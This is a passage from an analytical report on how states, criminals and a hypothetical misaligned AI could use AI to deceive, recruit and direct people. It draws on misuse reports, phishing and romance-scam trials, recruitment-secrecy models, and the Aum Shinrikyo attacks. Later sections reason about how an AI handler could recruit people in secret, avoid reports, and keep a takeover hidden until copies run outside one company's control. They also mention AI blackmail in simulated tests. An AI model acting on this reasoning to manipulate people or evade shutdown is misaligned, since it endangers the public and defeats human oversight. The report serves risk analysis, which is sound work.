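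The evidence on obedience is much weaker. Milgram's participants took orders from a scientist whose authority they accepted. Gavalas believed he was helping someone he loved, and the workers on RentAHuman hoped to be paid, so neither case is a good test of whether people obey a machine because it tells them to. Nobody knows how many users have ignored a similar suggestion from a chatbot, because ignored suggestions do not lead to court cases.

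## What have states and criminals gained by using AI?

States and criminals now use AI for much of the routine work of deceiving people, such as writing posts, translating messages, researching targets and keeping conversations going. This clearly saves them labour, but it is much less clear that they deceive more people, or persuade them to do more, than they would have without AI.

### What AI companies can see

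Most of the public evidence comes from companies that caught people misusing their AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including nine influence operations. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. Each company sees only the misuse it detects on its own products. Anthropic often sees operators preparing an operation, but has to rely on outside research to learn what happened after they published anything. It also picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what misuse is usually like.

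These limits could make AI look less or more useful to operators than it is. An operation that loses its accounts early has little time to find an audience, and more careful operators may escape notice or run AI models on their own computers. But people who sell influence may exaggerate, as Rid thinks Doppelganger's managers did. A Turkish technology company sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The platform's dashboard attributed millions of views and likes for one official to its fake accounts, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

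### Three influence operations

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (material confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The three operations below, two from Anthropic's report and one from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), show how differently operators use AI.

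| Operation | Operator | Work given to AI | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Writing articles and giving real ones a political slant | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement (Category Two) |
| "International Burke Institute" | ChatGPT users very likely in Russia | Writing social media posts and replies, designing logos | Posts on five platforms | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of several Telegram channels (low Category Three) |
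| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | A Russian speaker whom Anthropic links to the Wagner Group's influence branch | Writing scripts, posts and staff contracts, scoring journalists' work | Daily radio content | Radio listeners and readers of local news outlets (Category Four) |

LKM ran about 70 fake news sites and backed them with more than 300 fake accounts on X. It sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic thinks the agency took whichever side its customers paid for, but could not confirm who the customers were. AI made it cheap to fill the sites with articles, but few real people seem to have read them.

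The Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that was favorable to Russia. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the institute, but the operators filled its website mostly without ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Copying real scholarship was easy long before AI, and it probably made the site look more credible than invented research would have.

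The radio operation reached the widest audience of the three, but not because of AI. Wagner had created the station in 2017. The operator used Claude partly to manage staff, having it draft contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and advise on which journalists to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants. Naming them could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Across its nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media broadcast the material.

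Large operations still seem to need many people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded that the wider effort was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", which suggests that AI had not replaced its staff.

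### One man doing a team's work

AI lets one person do more alone. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster known as "bandcampro", who ran a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers while posing as a patriotic American veteran. From September 2025 he used AI to produce the channel's content, and eventually Google's Gemini wrote whole posts. Gemini also set up servers, fixed his code and helped him guess passwords. In one 16-hour session he moved his servers, set up email tools and designed a system that turned news stories into conspiracy theories. His costs were close to zero because he was probably using stolen access to Gemini.

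The system needed more supervision than he expected. He came back, probably after a night's sleep, to find it had been posting every 20 minutes and that some of the posts contained Russian slang. A chatbot he built for his subscribers was not working when the researchers examined it.

His known gains were modest. He cracked 29 website administrators' accounts, got into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets, but his scheme to sell subscribers a digital token ended before it made any meaningful money. The channel's size is weak evidence that AI can attract people. He opened it in February 2021, more than four years before he began using AI, so many of the subscribers may have joined before then.

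### A trial of AI-written phishing

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared phishing emails written by AI with ones written by human experts. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. Of those sent ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked, compared with 54 per cent of those sent emails by human experts and 54 per cent of those sent emails by AI. When a person checked and edited the AI's emails, the rate rose only to 56 per cent.

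With about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. It also measured only clicks, and someone who clicks may still refuse to type in a password. The models it tested are more than two years old, so current ones might do better.

The saving in labour was much clearer. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to look up one person and write a tailored email by hand. The AI did both for about four cents, and the information it found was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. But the experts in the trial sent everyone in their group the same invitation to apply for research work, and it did as well as the AI's tailored emails. A general offer like this suits a group of students and academics, but would probably do worse with people who have less in common.

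Some attackers now put more effort into gaining their targets' trust. *Google*, a Security Affairs summary of Google's findings, describes attackers who use AI to hold long, realistic conversations with targets before sending them malicious software.

### Romance scams

In a romance scam, a criminal spends weeks or months building a relationship with someone online, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could build that relationship. For a week, volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. They had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each, and the conversations were friendly, not romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

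Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46 per cent did what the AI asked and 18 per cent did what the human asked. They also rated the AI more trustworthy than the human and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. One volunteer suspected their new friend might be an AI, but accepted its explanation that it was typing between work projects.

The gap in compliance was only six people. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular jobs. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. The trial shows that an AI can pass as a friend for a week and get some people to do a small favour, but not that it would outperform a professional scammer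 or get anyone to hand over their savings.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to do the work. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of these people about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described an AI that built the relationship on its own. Insiders said the main obstacle to this was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Senior specialists took over to ask for large sums, since a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

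Anthropic found that by April 2026 a Chinese company had automated most of the conversation on more than 20 dating apps it had built, using AI characters that users took for real people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 characters exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users. Users paid to keep chatting, so the company could make money without persuading anyone to make a large investment. It still hired real people for live video calls, with roughly one real profile for every three AI ones. Anthropic does not say how much the company earned.

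### Has AI recruited any spies?

The clearest known attempt to recruit informants with AI took place in Syria and targeted people who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator was working in line with the Chinese government's interests, and Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

Claude helped with almost every step up to the request to spy. It searched messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. It scored how approachable they were. Over several days it drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator what to say next. The operator offered some of the targets money for information. A human ran the operation throughout, and Claude refused some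 requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to inform.

In another case, operators whom Anthropic links to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude hold the conversations itself. Claude studied about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copied his style and talked about politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators used the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to recruit people inside the country, but names no recruits. Impersonating someone the targets already trusted would have saved the operators much of the time a human recruiter spends getting to know people.

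Public warnings from security services mostly concern human recruiters. The Five Eyes agencies, for example, say that Chinese officers pose as consultants on job sites. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that chatbot companies could store sensitive questions, which others might then steal or misuse. *Chatbot Honeypot*, an opinion article published in Scientific American the same year, argued that a hostile developer could use a companion app to collect secrets from lonely officials, but reported no sign that the most popular apps were doing this. No AI is publicly known to have found, recruited and run a spy without a human handler.

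AI may also let a state obtain secrets without recruiting anyone. A spy service has less need to win over an official if it can read the official's email. A hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage automated much of its phishing and took emails from at least eight organisations.

### Volume, quality and new languages

The evidence is strongest for gains in volume. One man in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for videos aimed at rural voters. In China, a single office that monitors religious groups replaced "many teams of analysts" and produces thousands of investigations a month, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reported productivity gains in researching and deceiving targets. But producing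 more does not guarantee a larger audience. A Kenyan operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, and Anthropic found that they reached nobody beyond a network of fake accounts and paid influencers.

Almost all the evidence that AI makes each message more effective comes from experiments, including the laboratory studies in which AI changed more minds than expert debaters did. In the phishing trial, about 40 per cent of those who gave feedback on the AI's emails said the personal details made them more trusting, compared with about 20 per cent for the experts' email. But the same share of people clicked in both cases. None of the companies' reports compares an operation's success before and after it adopted AI, so any improvement in real operations is still unmeasured.

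It is well documented that operators use AI to write in new languages. The scam workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and the operator in Syria could not have held those conversations in Arabic without help. It is less clear whether the messages work as well as a native speaker's. The people in Syria were well placed to notice odd phrasing or a wrong military term, but no one has yet published how they responded.

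## What would AI add to a human-run operation, and what would it lack?

A spy service that starts using AI keeps its officers, money and safe houses, so AI adds to what it can already do. A misaligned AI acting alone would start with none of these. The table compares a human service without AI to an AI handler without human colleagues. "Observed" means there is evidence from real operations or trials, "inferred" means the claim seems to follow from such evidence, and "speculative" means nobody has yet shown it.

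| | Human service | AI handler |
|---|---|---|
| **People handled at once** | A few close relationships, or dozens of scripted chats (observed) | Thousands of paid chats (observed); thousands of recruits (speculative) |
| **Cost per contact** | High for a tailored approach, low for forced scam labour (observed) | Cents for a tailored email (observed); low for a whole recruitment (speculative) |
| **Languages** | Those its staff and translators speak (observed) | Many (observed); as convincing as a native speaker in all of them (speculative) |
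| **Memory** | Files, plus whatever the officer remembers (observed) | A week of consistent chat (observed); years of it (speculative) |
| **Patience** | Years, for a valuable recruit (observed) | No boredom or tiredness (inferred); a relationship lasting years (speculative) |
| **Knowledge of the target** | Slow to gather, but includes impressions from meetings (observed) | Fast searches of what people write online (observed); better choice of recruits (inferred) |
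| **Coordination** | Middlemen and recruits sometimes act without approval (observed) | Instant sharing between conversations (inferred); secret control of large groups (speculative) |
| **Money** | State or criminal funds, including cash (observed) | Small job offers with payment held in escrow (observed); large funds of its own (speculative) |
| **Physical presence** | Can meet recruits and inspect targets (observed) | None without hired people or robots (observed) |
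| **Protecting or threatening a recruit** | Can offer refuge or use violence (observed) | Blackmail in simulated tests (observed); real protection (speculative) |
| **Exposure to surveillance** | Cameras, phones, travel records and defectors (observed) | Chat logs and account checks (observed); no officer to follow (inferred) |

### Finding and reaching people

AI would help most in the early stages of recruitment, when a handler has to consider many people to find a few worth approaching. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report by the US think tank SCSP, describes a fictional case set in 2028. An AI system notices that a researcher in a foreign ministry has been posting anonymously about the ethics of government research and seems frustrated at work. It chats with the researcher on a technical message board for about a week. When the researcher suggests a secure way to stay in touch,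 a human officer takes over and arranges a meeting, posing as a corporate recruiter. SCSP thinks an AI could keep hundreds of these early conversations going at once.

AI can already sometimes do the first step, linking anonymous posts to a named person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and asked an AI agent to work out who the users were. It identified 226 of them (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times, for $1 to $4 a profile. These users were not trying to hide, so the agent would probably do worse with people who are. In a more realistic test, it apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details.

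A skilled investigator could do the same work in a few hours per person. AI makes it cheap enough to do for thousands of people, most of whom no spy service would have considered worth investigating. But a handler who knows who wrote an angry post still doesn't know whether that person would betray anyone. If the identification is wrong, the handler may contact someone who has no grievance and good reason to report the approach.

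The handler still has to get people to reply. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were paying attention. Including the cost of getting that attention, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but they thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that most such research used outdated models, and presents evidence that newer ones can be a powerful alternative to campaign advertising. The saving may therefore be larger now, but a more persuasive chatbot would still have to get people's attention first.

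SCSP also claims that an AI would never forget a detail. But the AI in Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam trial needed a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages, because the model could take in only a limited amount of text and could not track time. The researchers also programmed it to make small typing errors, wait before replying and go offline at night. With this help it stayed convincing for a week. Soviet intelligence waited six years for Philby to join MI6, and no trial of an AI handler has lasted anywhere near that long.

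### What a recruit might want from a handler

Someone who commits a serious crime for a handler may want to know what will happen if things go wrong. Moscow could offer Philby a home. An AI could offer advice and perhaps money, but it couldn't give anyone asylum or drive a getaway car. It could hire a driver, but that would add another person who could talk to the police. An AI could also lie about the protection it offered, as human handlers do, and an inexperienced recruit might not find out until after an arrest. Its lack of real protection would therefore matter most when recruiting people who know enough to ask for proof, such as intelligence officers and senior officials.

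SCSP argues that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country. It quotes Richard Moore, then head of MI6, who said the bond between a spy and an officer remains "uniquely stubbornly human". The romance-scam trial is some evidence against this, because volunteers trusted the AI more than their human partner. But they thought the AI was human, and they risked nothing by trusting it. SCSP warns that a recruit who risked their life for a handler and then discovered the handler was a machine might feel too betrayed to continue.

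An AI does not always become less persuasive when people know it is an AI. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had some chatbots say they were AI and others claim to be human. They detected no difference in how much the two groups of chatbots changed people's views, either immediately or five weeks later. However, the conversations were about college fees for undocumented immigrants, and someone who accepts an AI's argument about fees might still refuse to let it plan their escape from the police.

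### Mulligan's case for meeting in person

In a March 2026 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA officer, thinks AI will change how spies work but make them more valuable. The article describes how an officer preparing to meet a recruit could give a language model the recruit's social media posts and the agency's own reports, and get suggestions on what to say, which subjects to avoid, how to answer likely objections and what to wear.

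AI could also help vet recruits. Drones could check whether they work where they say they do, and software could scan their faces for signs of lying. One such system was 98 per cent accurate in a laboratory, though Mulligan expects it would do worse in the field. An AI could hold the first conversation with people who walk into an embassy offering secrets, since most are unhelpful or dangerous to meet.

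Security services get these tools too. If an officer brushes past someone in the street to pass a message, cameras and facial recognition could identify that person at once. Software could also search years of stored footage for suspicious patterns, which no security service has enough staff to do by hand. Mulligan sees a limit, because no service can investigate every paper cup dropped in a city in case it contains a message, though it can investigate every cup dropped by a known spy. Keeping an officer's identity secret therefore becomes more important, and a traitor who names colleagues does more harm.

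AI also helps people who sell false secrets. A foreign official with an impressive title but no real access could use a language model to invent plausible reports, then back them up with forged documents and videos. Such forgeries used to require the help of an intelligence agency.

Mulligan argues that this raises the value of human sources. If AI lets every country intercept messages and analyse satellite pictures cheaply, doing so will no longer give any of them much advantage. What a human source knows about a leader's intentions will still be scarce. A country might also hide its real phone calls among ten times as many fake ones, and a human source could help identify the real ones.

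The most important argument about AI manipulation is that as convincing fakes become common, it becomes rational to put less trust in anything that arrives by phone or computer. Messages designed to persuade deserve extra caution, because readers can't tell whether a message convinces them because it is true or because it is skilfully written. Old methods, such as meeting briefly or leaving a package at an agreed place, then become more valuable. Mulligan adds that if humans ever lost control of AI, they might need these methods to organise a response, since the AI could read or fake their electronic messages.

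### Would distrust stop an AI that works only online?

If everyone followed Mulligan's reasoning, an AI handler would struggle, because it can only communicate remotely and people would no longer trust remote messages. Officials with access to secrets might refuse to discuss anything important with someone they hadn't met in person. The AI could hire someone to meet them, but that person would have to be convincing and would learn something about the operation.

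However, Mulligan says the article is about what people ought to do, and many people do something else. *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, describes a talk by Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of Ukraine's security service, the SSU (also known as the SBU). Semykina said that Russian operatives phone elderly people, claim to be SSU officers and ask them to track a soldier or leave a package under a car. Many people who grew up in the Soviet Union believe anyone who claims to be from a security service. One retired soldier still believed after he was detained that he had been working for his own country.

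Some jobs also require very little trust. Someone who photographs a building for $50 does not need to know who is paying, as long as the money arrives. Mulligan's argument therefore applies much more when an AI tries to recruit an experienced insider for a dangerous betrayal than when it hires strangers for small jobs.

Fakes would also make an AI handler's job harder. The AI would be paying people it had never met and relying on the pictures they sent back, which they could have made with AI. It could pay a second person to check, much as Mulligan suggests security services might pay people nearby a small fee to inspect a suspicious piece of rubbish. But if the two reports disagreed, the AI would have to decide who was lying without being able to go and look.

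### How many people can a handler approach in secret?

If each person who hears an incriminating request independently reports it with probability *r*, the chance that none of *N* people reports it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. Nobody has measured *r* for this kind of request, so the figures below are only an illustration.

| Chance that each person reports | No reports from 10 people | No reports from 50 people | No reports from 500 people |
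|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost zero |

AI's ability to contact huge numbers of people is less useful for a secret plan than it seems. If one stranger in a hundred would agree to a job and one in a hundred would report it, a handler who asks 500 people is almost certain both to find a recruit and to be reported. Handlers can reduce the number of people able to report them by saying nothing incriminating until they know someone better, but this slows recruitment.

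The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose that in half of all campaigns the cover story is so good that nobody reports it, while in the other half 2 per cent of people do. The average reporting rate is still 1 per cent, but a campaign that approaches 500 people now has about a 50 per cent chance of drawing no reports, up from 0.7 per cent. Publicity can instead make reports more likely, because one news story may make everyone more suspicious at once.

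Even if someone reports an approach, the police may ignore the report, or arrest one person without realising that hundreds of others have received similar messages. If only one report in ten led them to the wider plan, a handler who approached 500 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting, would have a 61 per cent chance of keeping it hidden.

Research on whistleblowing suggests that *r* rises with the seriousness of the request. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) describes an analysis of earlier studies, which found that people were more likely to report wrongdoing when it was more serious. That would make a plan for mass murder harder to hide than a plan for vandalism. But the evidence is thin, because each finding came from only two to six studies. The research also concerns people who report their own organisations, and they have more to lose than a stranger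 who reports an odd message.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Some people join a plan and then have to keep quiet for years. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how long such a secret might last. If *N* people know it, and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it has come out after *t* years is:

L = 1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

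φ is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, which the formula uses as the expected number of leaks per year. The formula assumes that one leak is enough to expose the conspiracy and that *N* stays constant. It leaves out discovery by outsiders such as the police.

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three American secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The estimates of *p* ranged from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI case. With the lowest estimate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. With the highest, the same formula gives a limit of about 42 people.

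The large gap between those limits comes from very uncertain data. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) points out that Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, when the true number might have been in the hundreds or even tens. Counting too many people makes each of them look more discreet than they were, and Robbins finds the resulting leak rate implausibly low. Grimes had deliberately chosen high numbers to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. But his data also leave out conspiracies that were never discovered, which makes people look less discreet than they are.

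The original paper also had a mathematical mistake. When the number of conspirators fell over time, it calculated the risk as if the final number had applied from the start. The chance that a secret had already come out could therefore go down as people died, which is impossible. Three days after publication, a reader pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced *t*φ with the total of φ over the period, which doesn't change the results when the number of conspirators is constant.

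Another problem is that φ can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know, so the formula gives a secret shared by a million people a better than one-in-three chance of lasting a year. This hardly affects the results for small groups. A more serious problem with applying the formula to an AI operation is that Grimes's examples involved employees of established American institutions. A stranger who has taken $500 from an unknown account probably feels much less loyalty, so *p* could be far higher.

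Still, an AI handler might need fewer people who know the plan. Only those people count towards *N*, and a human service has many of them on its own staff. Ames, for example, worked for the CIA and gave away almost all its sources in the Soviet Union. An AI acting alone would have no colleagues to betray it and might tell no human its full purpose, but its plans might be in logs that the company running it could read. Anthropic caught operators in a similar way.

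### Why some campaigns survive exposure

Reporting a recruitment attempt can have little effect on a campaign that does not depend on secrecy, as Russia's recruitment in Ukraine shows. The Security Service of Ukraine runs a chatbot for reporting these attempts. *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) puts the total at more than 5,000 by April 2025, and LB.ua puts it at more than 18,000 by February 2026. Some of the people reporting may have been mistaken, and the figures come from a government at war. But if even a small fraction of the 18,000 reports were accurate, they would be more than enough to expose a secret plan.

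Russia's campaign has continued anyway. The SSU recorded more than 300 sabotage and terrorist incidents in 2026, according to figures published by Most (2026), a Ukrainian news site. The authorities uncovered 249 of them but prevented only 84. Few of the recruits know anything about the other jobs, and the handlers are in Russia, so arresting one recruit does little to stop the next attack.

Suppose a handler organises 20 separate jobs, each with a 50 per cent chance that someone reports it in time to stop it. On average, ten will still go ahead. But a covert takeover that needed all 20 jobs to stay secret would have about a one in a million chance of success, even if its recruits were no more likely to talk.

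An AI planning a takeover would be especially vulnerable to exposure if one company ran all its copies, because investigators who traced a single message back to it could persuade that company to switch every copy off. This would not work if copies were already running elsewhere, and investigators would not try it if they assumed a human had sent the message. The AI would need secrecy only until it was too late for anyone to stop it. A short operation would give the people involved less time to reveal it, although recruiting them and getting them into position could still take months.

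### People who do not know there is a secret

A courier who thinks a parcel contains clothes has nothing to report, so *r* may be close to zero before the harm happens. A handler could therefore involve many people with little risk of a leak. The deception works only for tasks that look harmless to the person doing them, and public warnings can make even those look suspicious. SSU's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* asks Ukrainians to report strangers who want them to deliver an unknown parcel or photograph a building. LB.ua describes a student in the Ternopil region who reported a recruitment attempt a few days after officers had visited her school. Her report prevented a crime and helped identify the handler.

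After an attack, *r* can rise to almost 100 per cent, because people who learn that someone has tricked them into harming others have a strong reason to talk. Some handlers kill participants before they can talk. Semykina described two boys, aged 15 and 17, who were carrying a bomb in the Ivano-Frankivsk region when their handler set it off remotely. One died and the other lost both legs. The first visible harm reveals to unwitting participants what they were part of, so they are better suited to a single attack than to a long series.

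The exception is a plan in which the harm never becomes obvious. In the scenario of the politician and the adviser, everyone the AI uses believes they acted honestly. None of them has a secret to leak, so someone would have to check the evidence to expose the plan, and it could involve many more people than Grimes's formula would allow.

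## Could manipulated people cause a catastrophe rather than scattered harm?

A secret plan that works may still cause only local damage. Whether it could cause a catastrophe depends on how many people it needs, what skills and access they have, and how long they must work on it.

### Hired strangers

Researchers counted 151 incidents in the first four years of Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe, and none of them caused mass casualties. Either Russia did not want to kill large numbers of Europeans, or its recruits could not do it. Which explanation is right matters because someone who wanted mass death, or an AI indifferent to it, would not share Russia's reasons for restraint.

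Russia has a strong reason to hold back, since an attack that killed hundreds in a NATO country could draw the whole alliance into a war. But restraint can't be the full explanation, because some of its operations came close to killing many people. In October 2024 Thomas Haldenwang, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, told parliament that the parcel that caught fire at the Leipzig depot would have brought down a plane if it had ignited in flight, and that only luck had kept it on the ground. Anyone who puts a firebomb into air freight has accepted that a plane may crash. The railway bombing in Poland and the drone plot at Leipzig's airport were also near misses.

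Russia already bombs Ukrainian cities, so fear of a wider war can hardly restrain it there. Its recruits in Ukraine have carried out many more attacks, but the known ones have mostly destroyed vehicles or buildings, or killed a few people at a time. Islamic State had no wish to limit deaths either, but its remotely directed attacks killed far fewer people than its trained team did in Paris. A handler without Russia's restraint would probably kill more people, but would still find it hard to kill thousands using untrained strangers.

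Small attacks could also add up to a catastrophe if they disabled something a whole country depends on, such as the power grid. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid so far. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to an attack that large, and thinks the main limit is the attackers' operational capacity.

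Hired saboteurs would face a similar limit, because they would have to do damage faster than engineers could repair it. The 151 incidents in Europe average about three a month across the continent. To disable a country, a handler would need many recruits to act within days of one another, which would make the plan much more vulnerable to unreliable recruits and leaks.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A committed group can attempt things that hired strangers can't. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that had money, scientists and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who wanted to bring about the end of the world. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult grew out of a yoga studio he ran in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and roughly two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It bought a Russian military helicopter,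 as well as land in Australia where it hoped to mine uranium for nuclear weapons.

In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain biological weapons. They made huge quantities of what they hoped was botulinum toxin and later anthrax, and sprayed it around Tokyo and near American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, this harmed nobody, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves.

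The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. That attack and an earlier one with sarin killed 20 people in total, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The attacks still fell far short of what Asahara wanted.

Asahara had solved most of the problems a manipulative AI would face. About a dozen members of his inner circle, some of them highly educated, were willing to kill for him. Their violence had built up gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and the cult secretly burned the body. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who had tried to leave, and then a lawyer who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one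 easier and leaving harder. Ordinary members worked in the weapons plants, often without knowing what they were making.

The authorities did little to stop them. When one of the anthrax releases covered a neighbourhood in foul-smelling slime, residents complained and the police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack. Asahara had willing recruits, unwitting helpers and several years to work, and still failed to cause a catastrophe.

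### Would AI advice have made the difference?

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on accounts of the weapons programme from former Aum leaders, some of them on death row, but even they could not say for certain why the biological part had failed. The most likely reason is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. It avoided buying one for fear that the police could trace the purchase. Bleek doubts that a better strain would have been enough, because the cult would have had trouble growing and spreading it.

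Danzig attributed much of the failure to a lack of practical experience. He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The head of the biological programme had studied viruses, not bacteria. The cult was also poorly managed. It lost interest in projects quickly and started mass production without checking that the product was worth making. Others have suggested that the anthrax release was only a trial run, or that a member sabotaged it.

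*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) considers which of these obstacles a chatbot might remove. The paper covers the knowledge and skills in the table below, and the other entries are inferences from Bleek's account.

| Possible reason for failure | Could AI advice have removed it? |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding basic facts | Probably |
| Lacking know-how that specialists seldom write down | Partly, if someone can put it into words |
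| Lacking manual skill | Hardly, unless robots do the work |
| Having no dangerous strain | Not by itself, because someone still has to supply one |
| Impatience and poor management | Only if the leader listened |
| Sabotage by a member | No |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of how much AI advice helps in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

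The AI may still have helped despite that result. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The best estimate is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent mistakes in the models' advice, which models from 2026 make less often. Bad advice therefore held participants back as well as a lack of manual skill, and a repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger benefit. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn against relying on inexperience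 to keep people safe.

Some researchers thought AI was already good enough before the trial began. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that models from 2024 could guide a motivated user, citing the instructions the models gave to experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI greatly helped novices with biology tasks on a computer. But the trial was the only one of these studies in which novices had to do the physical work themselves. It also tested people working alone, so it is weak evidence about a group like Aum, which had trained scientists and could pay for years of mistakes.

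People planning violence already ask chatbots for help. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) that its investigators got four popular chatbots to produce feasible attack plans within hours.

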